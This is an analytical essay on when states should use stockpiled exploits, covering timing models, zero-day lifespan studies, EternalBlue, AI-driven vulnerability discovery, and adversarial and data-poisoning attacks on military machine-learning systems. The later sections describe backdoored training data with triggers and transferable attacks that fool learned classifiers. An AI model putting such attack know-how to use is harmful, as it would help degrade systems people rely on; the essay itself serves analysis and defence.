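Axelrod and Iliev compared their model with four cases, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Stuxnet relied on four zero-days, so repairing any one of them might have stopped it. If each had a 90 percent chance of lasting a year, independently of the others, the chance that all four would last was only 66 percent. But the worm was stealthy. It sped up some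 centrifuges in short bursts while the control panel showed nothing wrong, and it stayed hidden for 17 months. Low persistence, high stealth and urgent stakes all favor early use, and Stuxnet was apparently used early.

Iran then attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco. The malware spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed promptly and cleaned up within four days. Such low stealth would normally favor waiting. Axelrod and Iliev suppose that Iran's leaders saw high stakes in showing that they were not passive. China's hackers kept spying on American companies even though the victims often caught them and little was at stake on any one day. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that the hackers expected their tools to become obsolete soon or some victims not to notice.

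The fourth case involved trade rather than computers. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with a Japanese patrol ship. China halted exports of rare earths, which electronics manufacturers need, and Japan released the captain within three days. China controlled 97 percent of world exports and could probably have kept that control for years, because other countries were happy to close their own mines and buy from China. After the halt, Japan, the United States and others invested in production outside China. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for a more important dispute.

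This is a weak test of the model. Nobody measured the stakes beforehand in any of the four cases, and Axelrod and Iliev inferred them partly from what the governments did. When a government's behavior did not fit the model, they judged that it had made a mistake. They may be right about China, but if so, the case counts against the premise that states save such advantages for a war, because China had good reason to wait and still used up a lasting advantage in a dispute over one fishing captain. The Israeli commander complained that his own government had made a similar mistake in 1982 by using its anti-missile methods in a small war.

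### What the formula leaves out

In the model, the owner knows the probabilities, but a real government has to guess them, and it is hard to tell a 1 percent annual chance of war from a 5 percent chance. That difference alone moves the break-even persistence from 0.27 to 0.61. Researchers have at least measured how long some software flaws stay secret, but the odds that a method of fooling a particular drone will keep working depend on when the drone's maker next retrains the software.

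The formula assigns a value of zero to an exploit that has stopped working, but an army that has built an offensive around the exploit could lose a great deal. Suppose a success is worth 100, as before, a failure is worth −100, and the army cannot test the exploit without exposing it. With a persistence of 0.9, the exploit has a 59 percent chance of working after five years, so the average result of relying on it is a gain of 18. After seven years the chance is 48 percent, and the average result is a loss. Commanders who understood this would want the exploit only as an addition to a plan that could succeed without it.

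Axelrod assumed that the stakes do not depend on the owner's decisions, so in the example war breaks out by chance. But governments decide whether to start wars, and holding an exploit may affect that decision. He also ignored risk aversion. A government that cares more about avoiding a disastrous defeat than about its average result might choose a different threshold.

Persistence can also fall because more people are looking for flaws. Axelrod and Iliev argue that a growing market in zero-days makes it more likely that someone else will find the flaw an exploit relies on and sell it to the intended victim. Owners would then have reason to lower their thresholds for using exploits and act sooner.

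### Paulson and Griffin's alternative

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, criticize the model as impractical. They consider "stakes" too vague, because every situation looks high-stakes in a polarized political debate. They also object that the model treats the stakes as independent of time, when tomorrow's stakes depend on today's. They add that attacks can bring lasting losses, such as the damage to relations with Germany after reports that the United States had tapped Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone.

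Paulson and Griffin are right about time, since a crisis this week makes a crisis next week more likely. Their point about losses is only partly fair, because an owner can subtract expected losses from the gain. Axelrod and Iliev themselves wrote that Stuxnet's planners should have counted the harm of breaking a precedent against industrial sabotage. Paulson and Griffin also fear that the model encourages governments to use cyberweapons "early and often". That is true of stealthy weapons, but in the war example the model favors waiting.

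In their own model the owner chooses a date, τ, instead of a threshold. A gain G(t) and a loss L(t), which is a negative number, both vary with time. The value of attacking at τ is

V(τ) = (wP)^τ G(τ) + Σ w^t [G(t) S^(t−τ) + L(t)(1 − S^(t−τ))]

where the sum covers every period after τ, and the owner uses expected values for gains and losses that are still unknown. The first term is the immediate gain, reduced for delay and for the chance that the weapon did not survive the wait. In each later period the weapon brings a further gain if it is still undiscovered and a loss if the victim has found it.

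Paulson and Griffin prove that if gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily after the attack, the best choice is to attack now or never. If the total value of attacking today is positive, waiting only reduces it, and if the total is negative, no later date makes it positive.

The formula seems to contain a mistake, because it multiplies only the first gain by the chance that the weapon still works after the wait. A weapon that stopped working before the attack cannot produce later gains or losses either, so the same factor should apply to the whole sum. The rule still holds after this correction, because waiting τ periods multiplies the whole value by (wP)^τ, which shrinks it without changing its sign. But the rule has little bearing on a state waiting for war, which waits because it expects the gain to rise sharply when war begins.

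Paulson and Griffin also let the gain move up or down at random by a fixed step each period, and ran 10,000 simulations of ten periods each. The best time to attack was usually the last period with a step of 5, and around the first period with a step of 50. They concluded that uncertainty about future gains can favor early use. However, they picked the best date in each run after seeing the whole run, which no commander can do. An owner who can watch events and act only if the stakes rise usually benefits from large swings, because downward swings do no harm if the exploit stays unused.

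They reanalyzed the same four cases and agreed that China had used its power over rare earths too soon. Their model requires estimates of persistence and stealth as well as gains and losses over time, so it is not much easier to apply than the model they criticize.

### When a rival may find the same flaw

Axelrod and Iliev acknowledged that their model has only one decision-maker. Other researchers have modeled two states that use the same software, so a flaw found by one is a danger to both. In *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010), each state can either exploit a flaw or disclose it so that everyone can repair it. According to the summary in *How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017), the first state to find the flaw should always attack. But in the 2010 model, each state makes only one choice before the game ends.

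*A Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Conflict in Cyberspace* (Schramm, Alderson and colleagues, 2012) added time to the analysis. In its game, an exploit becomes more damaging as its owner develops it, but the rival may discover the same flaw in any period. Once both sides know the flaw, both attack immediately. One side's gain is the other's loss, so if waiting helps one side, it hurts the other, which will therefore attack.

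A state that alone knows of the flaw should wait only while its weapon gains more value over the next period than the state expects to lose by waiting. That expected loss is the rival's chance of discovering the flaw in that period, multiplied by the damage the rival could then do with a newly made weapon. In one example, the weapon's value rises by 1 each period until it reaches 5. The rival has a 20 percent chance of discovering the flaw each period and could then do damage worth 1, so the expected loss is 0.2 a period. The owner should wait until the weapon's value reaches 5 and then attack.

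The game assumes that each side always knows whether the other has found the flaw, which is unrealistic when exploits are kept secret. Bao and colleagues dropped that assumption and let each side act repeatedly, by attacking, releasing a patch, or stockpiling the exploit. A victim that detects an attack may copy the exploit and use it against the attacker, and either side may work out an exploit from the other's patch. In this model, attacking is not always best. Sometimes both sides should disclose the flaw, and sometimes one should release a patch and then attack before the other has finished installing it. To deter an attack, a state must be able to copy exploits and patch its own systems quickly.

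The risk that an exploit will be copied is much like the fear that delayed Britain's use of Window. The single-owner formula can account for this risk only as a deduction from the gain.

Chen, Han and colleagues, in *Disclose or Exploit?* (2020), ask how long a state should exploit a flaw before disclosing it. They assume that waiting brings no benefit, so a state that intends to attack does so as soon as its code is ready. They acknowledge that a state might wait if it needed several exploits for one coordinated attack, as with Stuxnet, but leave such cases for later work.

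These games mostly favor earlier action than the war example does, largely because none of them includes a future war that would suddenly make the exploit more valuable. If a rival has a 20 percent chance each year of finding and fixing the flaw, persistence in the war example falls from 0.9 to 0.72. The exploit is then worth about 13 instead of 22, but saving it for war is still worth twice as much as using it every year.

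## How long stockpiled software vulnerabilities stay secret

Ordinary software is the one area where researchers have measured how long withheld exploits last. The best figures come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by RAND, an American research institute, of 207 exploits shared by a private group of exploit writers. The study calls the group BUSBY to hide its identity. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its exploits, so its collection probably resembles what an intelligence agency would hold.

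### An average life of seven years

The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016. More than half relied on flaws that were still publicly unknown when the records ended, so their full lifespans were unknown. Leaving them out would have made exploits look shorter-lived than they were, so Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. This method counts an exploit that has worked for five years so far as lasting at least five years.

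Ablon and Bogart estimated that the 127 exploits with good enough dates lasted 6.9 years on average from the day BUSBY found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The average could plausibly be anywhere from 5.4 to 8.8 years. Ablon and Bogart describe this as the range for how long any given exploit will probably last, but that can't be right, because the shortest-lived and longest-lived quarters both fall outside it.

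If exploits failed at a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean a persistence of about 0.87, close to the 0.9 in the earlier example of an exploit saved for war. The true figure could be higher or lower. The data leave out 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share and may have been among the best. Ablon and Bogart also don't separate exploits that customers were using from those held unused, so their average mixes persistence with stealth.

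RAND's 2017 report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* examined whether features such as the type of flaw or the operating system affected how long an exploit lasted. It found no clear effect, though the sample was small. Exploits that BUSBY, the pseudonymous group that supplied the data, had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

An exploit can also stop working without anyone discovering the flaw it uses, because programmers may accidentally remove the flaw when they rewrite part of the program. One team of exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that they liked this to happen after about 18 months, so they could sell the customer a new exploit. Other flaws are "immortal" because the software's maker no longer updates it.

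### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in BUSBY's collection. The share was under 1 percent over 90 days and 40 percent over the whole 14 years. The yearly rate looks too low for an average life of 6.9 years, since flaws lost at a steady 5.7 percent a year would last about 17 years on average. This is probably partly because the rate is a median, so a few years of heavy losses hardly affect it.

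Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates in public records. They counted serious flaws that at least two people had independently reported to the developer. These made up 10.8 percent of flaws in Google's Chrome browser (195 of 1,798), 14 percent in the Firefox browser and 21.9 percent in the Android phone system, but only two of 57 in OpenSSL, an encryption library. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. An earlier version of the paper put the Chrome and Firefox rates about three percentage points higher, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's own testing software had generated.

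The two studies sampled different flaws and different people. Herr and colleagues included anyone who reported a flaw, and many of those people were searching the same open-source programs for the same rewards. Flaws that are easy to find tend to attract several reports. BUSBY's experts chose flaws for their value in operations, often in closed-source Microsoft products, and RAND checked only whether someone had later disclosed them. Herr and colleagues could count a second discovery only if it came before the patch, because people have little reason to report a flaw afterward. Their rediscovery rates may therefore be too low even for the programs they studied.

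A state most wants to know whether its enemy has found the same flaw, but neither study measured this. Ablon and Bogart thought the overlap between two intelligence agencies might be higher than their figure, because both would search in similar ways. It might also be lower, because each would stop after finding a few good exploits for a given target.

Rediscoveries also tend to come in clusters. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years, and then two teams found it within days of each other. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that a published flaw leads other people to examine the same code. A state with five exploits for one program could therefore lose several of them in a month.

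A later RAND report, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, found much shorter lifespans. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues studied 233 flaws, most of which attackers had exploited. For each flaw, they measured the time from the last major update before somebody discovered it until the developer released a patch.

| Type of software | Flaws | Median life (days) | Average life (days) |
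|---|---|---|---|
| Business networks and servers | 10 | 510 | 1,115 |
| Home routers and similar devices | 8 | 1,169 | 1,078 |
| Industrial control systems | 8 | 167 | 268 |
| Desktop operating systems | 60 | 82 | 165 |
| Phones | 20 | 91 | 132 |
| Desktop programs and browsers | 98 | 63 | 126 |

These figures almost certainly underestimate how long a flaw stays secret. The sample contains no flaws that are still secret, and for a flaw that survived several major updates, the method counts only the time since the last one. The differences between types of software are more informative, though some are based on only eight or ten flaws. Tierney and colleagues used them to estimate that the Marine Corps would have to spend $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five cyber weapons working.

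### Whether to disclose a flaw or keep it

A government that finds a flaw in widely used software can tell the developer, whose patch will protect everyone, including the government's own citizens, or it can keep the flaw secret for use in spying and war. The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. An agency that finds a new flaw notifies a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), which informs the other agencies. If they disagree, a board of intelligence, military and civilian departments votes. Each year, the board reconsiders every flaw it has kept secret. Agreements with private sellers or foreign partners can prevent disclosure.

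Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator under President Obama, listed some of the questions officials ask when deciding whether to disclose a software flaw. They consider how widely Americans use the software, how much harm an enemy could do with the flaw, and how likely someone else is to find it. They also ask whether the government could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it.

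One reason to keep some flaws secret is that there may be no other way to watch a well-defended opponent. Rob Joyce, the White House coordinator in 2017, wanted to be able to use them against "extremely capable actors" (National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017). Disclosure may also bring the public little benefit. Ablon and Bogart point out that if software contains many flaws, patching one leaves an attacker plenty of others, and if flaws are rare and hard to find, an enemy probably won't find the same one. Disclosing flaws has also meant losing the ability to use them. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes the remark, "We have given up some really exquisite capabilities."

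But even a small chance of rediscovery may be unacceptable if millions of people depend on the software. Herr told CyberScoop that the rediscovery rates he had found were high enough that the government should keep fewer flaws or examine them more aggressively.

Deciding whether to disclose a flaw is much easier when the flaw is in an enemy's weapon. If only the enemy uses a certain drone, telling its manufacturer about a flaw protects nobody at home. The argument for disclosure applies only if the drone shares components with equipment that the state or its allies use.

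### EternalBlue

The best-known failure of secrecy involved EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. It let an attacker take over a computer without its user clicking on anything, so a malicious program could spread by itself. Former officials said the NSA used it for more than five years and gained a great deal of intelligence.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. On March 14, 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, Microsoft patched the Windows flaw that one of these tools, EternalBlue, exploited. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On May 12, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. The United States blamed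 North Korea for the attack.

On June 27, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, a program that destroyed data. They released it through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, but it soon spread to companies around the world. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya also stole passwords, which let it infect computers that already had the patch.

The White House published its disclosure rules five months later, amid what The Washington Times (2017) called growing concern about the government's hoarding of exploits. No one could have predicted this danger from rediscovery rates, because they leave out theft. EternalBlue also remained effective long after it stopped being secret, because many organizations had not installed Microsoft's patch. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch, and NotPetya struck 105 days after.

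### What AI has changed since 2025

The RAND data end in 2016, when finding a flaw took a skilled person a long time. In August 2025, AI systems in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found 54 of 70 flaws the organizers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic launched in the spring of 2026, found thousands of zero-days in testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. Anthropic at first gave access only to selected companies and maintainers of critical software, through a program called Project Glasswing. More than 99 percent of the flaws had no patch when Anthropic announced them, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure. Soon after the launch, the newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that the security company VulnCheck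 could tie only one entry in the public vulnerability catalog directly to Project Glasswing. The true number is probably higher, because catalog entries don't always record how someone found a flaw.

In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would initially limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. Such limits don't cover models that anyone can download. A researcher has already used one such model, Kimi K3, to find new vulnerabilities, according to Aspen Digital.

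Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, became public the following month. Researchers had found them with the help of AI. Together, they let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Wiz said AI had made it much easier to turn the decade-old bug into a working exploit. Details leaked before the planned announcement (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*), and PHP's developers released patches on October 21.

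According to Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026), OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That may be true, but Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) reports that several security companies also saw early attempts. The attackers could have learned of the flaws from the leak or found them independently. Many website operators spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP.

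### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

Some weaknesses are in the mathematics a program relies on, so rewriting the program does not remove them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and improve an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use.

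Anthropic (2026) reported more serious findings in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses "have always existed", so a foreign intelligence agency could have found them years ago, though no public evidence suggests that one did. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

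Anthropic and OpenAI saw no immediate threat to the public from the encryption flaws their models found. Three days earlier, however, the NSA had called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

The remedy is to switch to newer standards that rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Any state that has secretly held an exploit for one of these weaknesses now knows roughly when the exploit will stop working against careful targets.

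The discoveries also leave private companies knowing about undisclosed flaws, a situation the disclosure process was not designed for because it deals with flaws held by government agencies. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security that set up classified tests of how well models find vulnerabilities. According to that month's *Policy Pulse* (2026), the order did not address how the flaws should reach the people who have to fix them.

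### Whether stockpiles will drain or refill

Faster discovery could shrink stockpiles, because defenders will find and fix the flaws that old exploits rely on. OpenAI, Anthropic and others took this hopeful view in an August 2026 open letter, which described a "defenders' window" for fixing weaknesses that had built up for years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). But attackers have similar tools and might refill their stockpiles faster than defenders can patch.

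Long before AI could find software flaws, researchers disagreed about the value of looking for them. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005), Eric Rescorla doubted that the effort was worthwhile. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) reached a more favorable conclusion from Chrome and Firefox records, where finding and patching flaws had made it harder for attackers to find any.

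The PHP case offers some evidence for each prediction. Anyone holding an exploit for the decade-old bug could no longer use it against servers whose operators installed the patch. But in November PHP's developers patched seven more critical vulnerabilities, one of which remained because an October fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

A stockpile can also stay the same size while its contents change faster. Suppose a state finds ten exploits a year and each lasts 6.9 years on average, so its stockpile settles at 69. If AI triples both the number it finds and the rate at which they fail, the stockpile is still 69, but the average exploit lasts only 2.3 years and persistence falls from 0.87 to about 0.65. The state can break into as many systems as before, but it can't count on any particular exploit for a war several years away.

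For now, stockpiles seem more likely to refill, because AI has sped up finding flaws far more than installing patches. That could change as AI does more of the repair work, which the DARPA contest showed it can do.

A state may hardly need a stockpile if it can find a new flaw and build an exploit in the week before a war, and it would then have little to lose to theft. BUSBY's developers typically took 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit, and AI has made that work easier. The state would still need an up-to-date copy of the enemy's software, which is much harder to get for a missile battery than for a web server.

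### Military systems

Armed forces tend to patch slowly. Updates may not reach a ship at sea or a drone in a crate, and engineers must retest a weapon after changing its software. No public study seems to have measured the delay, but industrial control systems may be a fair comparison. Tierney and colleagues found that makers of these systems issued minor updates every 178 days on average, compared with every 20 days for phones. Ablon and Bogart add that operators often keep old versions running because upgrading would interrupt their work.

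Outside researchers reported a fifth of Android's serious flaws twice, but they generally can't examine military software. An exploit against a weapon could therefore last longer than one against a browser. It is also harder to find, since the attacker may have to capture the equipment or steal its code.

AI might help the defender more in military software than on the open internet. A military that owns the source code can search all of it, while an enemy may have only one damaged drone to study. Old code that nobody is adding to also has a limited number of flaws, so each repair leaves fewer. But the military has to install the repairs, and if it finds hundreds of flaws and takes three years to fix them, its list of flaws would be as valuable to a thief as the NSA's tools were to the Shadow Brokers.

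## Whether exploits against machine learning can be stored

RAND found that exploits against ordinary software last about seven years on average. Nobody has kept a comparable record for machine learning software, so the evidence for the second premise, that exploits against military AI still work after being stored, comes from laboratory experiments and a few field tests.

A zero-day depends on particular lines of code. Once its owner has tested it on a private copy of the program, it will work on every identical copy until somebody changes those lines. A radar's weakness comes from physics, so foil of the right length confused German radars for as long as they kept the same wavelength. An attacker can exploit a flaw in a neural network by changing what the sensor receives, as with foil, but a software update can remove the flaw, as with a zero-day. The flaw is also less dependable than either.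 It is spread over a great many weights that no programmer wrote, and an attack on it usually works only some of the time.

### Four ways to mislead a learned system

An attacker can alter the appearance of the objects a system is meant to detect, as with the heated panels or the striped Russian trucks. A former CIA official gives a similar example in The Cipher Brief, of a pattern on a vehicle that makes a reconnaissance drone classify the vehicle as civilian infrastructure. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) reports that networks that recognize targets in radar images relied more on the background than on the target, so an attacker could alter the background too.

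False sensor signals are another method. Waltzman and Szayna (2019), in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, imagine an American tank brigade whose vision software mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire, although the enemy never breaks into a computer. The crews shoot at their own side two miles away, and six soldiers die. The story is based on a real incident that involved no such software, so people can make this mistake too.

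An enemy can also attack a system before it is finished by tampering with its training data. Some tampering only makes the system less accurate, but a backdoor leaves it working normally until it encounters a trigger, a feature the attacker chose in advance. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers altered one percent of the training data for software that detects malicious files. The software then accepted 97 percent of the malicious files that carried the trigger.

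Finally, an attacker can exploit behavior that is correct but predictable. Israel exploited people this way in 1982, when its drones led Syrian crews to switch on their radars. If a type of drone always attacks the largest vehicle in a column, the enemy can put a large, worthless vehicle at the back. Decoys can also produce so many false alarms that the people who check the alarms stop trusting the software.

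### Transfer and the RAND experiment

An attacker without the enemy's software can train a substitute classifier to do the same job and work out which changes to an input fool it. If the same changes also fool the enemy's classifier, the attack transfers.

An attack built against one network can work on another because networks that learn the same task from similar pictures tend to rely on similar features. Two classifiers built independently may both count dark green toward "truck". An army is well placed to build a substitute for an enemy's truck recognizer, because it owns the trucks and can photograph them as often as it likes. It can do this at home, without capturing a drone or breaking into a computer network.

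In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND measured how much an attacker loses by working from a substitute. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, such as dogs, ships and trucks. The network labeled 73 percent of new pictures correctly. They then attacked it, varying how much the attacker knew. In the table, "design" means the number and arrangement of the network's layers.

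| What the attacker knew | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training pictures and design | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training pictures only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |
| Neither, and the attacker's own pictures were blurred | 20% |

Random guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time, and even the attacker who had neither the pictures nor the design reduced the classifier to little better than that. An attacker with complete knowledge lowered the accuracy by only another ten percentage points. Judging by these figures, a state could prepare an attack in its own laboratory almost as well as it could with a stolen copy of the enemy's software.

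However, the experiment was easy for the attacker. Each picture was only 32 by 32 pixels, and the attacker could edit any pixel directly, which is impossible in the field. The attacker's pictures also seem to have come from the same collection as the target's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this collection is so uniform that the substitute may have closely resembled the target. They blurred the pictures to imitate a different camera, but an enemy's real training images might differ in many other ways, including season, terrain and viewing angle. They warn that results will vary from case to case and recommend that the Pentagon repeat the test on models it uses.

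### Field tests on vehicles

The same RAND team tested printed patterns in the desert. They attached the patterns to a Jeep and drove it around a remote property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They had complete knowledge of the three detection models they were trying to fool. When they pasted the patterns into images on a computer, detection fell to nearly zero. On the real Jeep, the patterns worked only when the drone was below about 100 feet, or 30 meters, because the camera could not capture them clearly from higher up.

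More recent tests have had mixed results. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put printed patterns on and around real cars and filmed them from about 40 and 60 meters up. The detector's confidence scores for the cars fell to between 20 and 75 percent of normal. Whether that is enough to hide a car depends on the detection threshold. They too had full knowledge of the detector, which was an older design. Strips laid around the car worked best in computer tests, but a pattern on the roof worked better outdoors, so an army that relied on the computer tests would have stockpiled the less effective pattern.

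Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, found that a printed decal did not work at the heights they had designed it for. They photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles from distances equivalent to heights of about 20 to 50 meters, and the detector still found the vehicle in all 21 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 13 percent. In simulation, the decal's success rate against another type of machine learning model fell from 69 percent at heights of 19 to 30 meters to 4 percent at 50 to 63 meters. Against object detectors, between half and nine-tenths of the simulated effect came from the presence of a decal of that size, whatever its pattern.

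Simulations by Shrestha and colleagues suggest why a stored pattern would be weaker than one made for a particular situation. When they designed a separate printable pattern for each of 24 images, every pattern worked. A single pattern designed for all vehicles, heights and angles worked on 42 percent of the same images. Anyone who paints a fleet of trucks before a war has to use the single pattern, because they can't know which direction the drones will come from.

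There is little other field evidence. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used model cars at 1:24 scale for its "real-world" tests. There is even less evidence for attacks on radar. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) fooled a radar classifier 69.1 percent of the time with four metal reflectors placed on and near the target, but only in simulation and with full knowledge of the model. They write that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on the kind of imaging radar they studied. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) designed an attack that they think a jammer could produce, and armies already own jammers.

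### Why RAND thought ordinary camouflage was usually better

After their desert test, Zhang and colleagues at RAND concluded that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects are less of a danger to the US military than academic research implies. They estimated that a pattern might have to be as big as a football field to work at the distances from which surveillance aircraft operate, which would make it useless for a moving truck. Even a pattern that worked in 99 percent of video frames would let the software identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. That calculation assumes, as they acknowledge, that errors in successive frames are unrelated. A pattern that hides a truck in one frame will probably hide it in the next, so the gaps between identifications could be much longer.

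They also found that cruder methods often worked better. In a test with recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers, software identified the speaker 82 percent of the time. A sophisticated adversarial attack reduced this to 70 percent, but adding static reduced it to 56 percent and lowering the sampling rate to 32 percent. The comparison is a little unfair because the sophisticated attack was designed to fool transcription software. Even so, an army with smoke, nets and jammers may not need adversarial patterns.

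Combining sensors makes hiding harder still, because a printed pattern does nothing to a radar or a radio receiver. But the software has to combine them well. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car had a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, but in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash its software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. Zhang and colleagues conclude that several sensors can fail on the same unusual case, so a majority vote among them may not be enough.

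RAND's skepticism is well founded for the problem it studied, hiding one valuable object from distant surveillance. The report left decoys for later work and did not assess attacks through the enemy's computer networks. Attack drones also come much closer than surveillance aircraft. This gives the defender of the trucks some help, but a drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers the last 30 meters in about a second, so a pattern that works only at that range may take effect after the drone has locked on.

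Withheld exploits are still a danger even though ordinary methods have the advantage, because an army can keep a crude method secret too. The heated panels in the invented case, for example, are closer to ordinary camouflage than to a computed pattern. A crude method may work very well if the enemy has never trained its software to deal with it.

### What retraining repairs

When programmers find a flaw in ordinary software, they can usually change the faulty lines and leave the rest alone. Hoffman argues that engineers cannot patch a learned flaw this way and have to retrain the model, perhaps on examples of the attack. Retraining also changes how the model responds to other inputs, so a model that gets better at resisting one deception may get worse at resisting another. He quotes two specialists in machine-learning security, Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, who compare existing defenses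 to "a game of whack-a-mole". He also cites a study in which researchers defeated 13 defenses that their colleagues had thought effective.

RAND's report calls updating a model against a known attack "often trivial". In its radar simulation, metal reflectors on vehicles cut the detection score from 57 to 32 out of 100, and retraining on images with reflectors brought it back to 56. Such repairs are compatible with Hoffman's argument that other flaws will remain or appear. The enemy will probably always have some exploitable flaw, but it may not be the one that a state withholding an exploit has prepared for.

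Engineers may even repair a flaw by accident. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports that specialists at a workshop thought flaws might be "highly ephemeral" where engineers keep retraining a model on new data. An attack might also fail against some units if each had its own adjusted version of the model. But retraining can be expensive or make the model less accurate on normal inputs, so organizations may leave a known flaw in place.

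A new version of a model can make a stored exploit less reliable. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a classifier that Google used in Gmail. The attack succeeded 90 percent of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, but 35 percent of the time against a version that differed only in the random numbers used during training. Preparing the attack on several substitute models recovered much of the lost success rate.

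If every retraining cut an exploit's chance of working by the same proportion as a drop from 90 to 35 percent, about 39 percent of the original chance would remain after one retraining and 15 percent after two. The second figure is already below 27 percent, the yearly persistence at which waiting stopped being worthwhile in the earlier war example. The real decline is probably slower, because an exploit that has survived one retraining is likely to depend on something all the versions share, such as a gap in the training images, and so has a better chance of surviving the next.

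Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested attacks over a longer period. They altered images to fool four leading image classifiers of 2015, then tried the images on other models. The images worked well against models of that time but were almost useless against later ones, whose developers did not need to know about the attack. Military software may change more slowly, since an army could keep the same network design for a decade, but the software's makers also have reason to adopt a better design when they can.

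An attacker can make up some of this disadvantage by studying several versions of a model. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) considers an opponent who uses all the earlier versions to prepare an attack on the next. A state that had recovered a drone from each generation could do the same. It could look for a weakness that had lasted through every update so far, and would have more reason to expect that weakness to last through another.

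### Persistence and stealth of each kind of attack

Nobody has measured persistence or stealth for attacks on military AI, so the ratings below are rough judgments from the evidence above. "Low" means less than about a 30 percent chance that the exploit will still work a year later, and "high" means more than 70 percent.

| Attack | Persistence | Stealth | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed pattern on a vehicle | Low | Low | Retraining changes the details it depends on, and people can photograph it |
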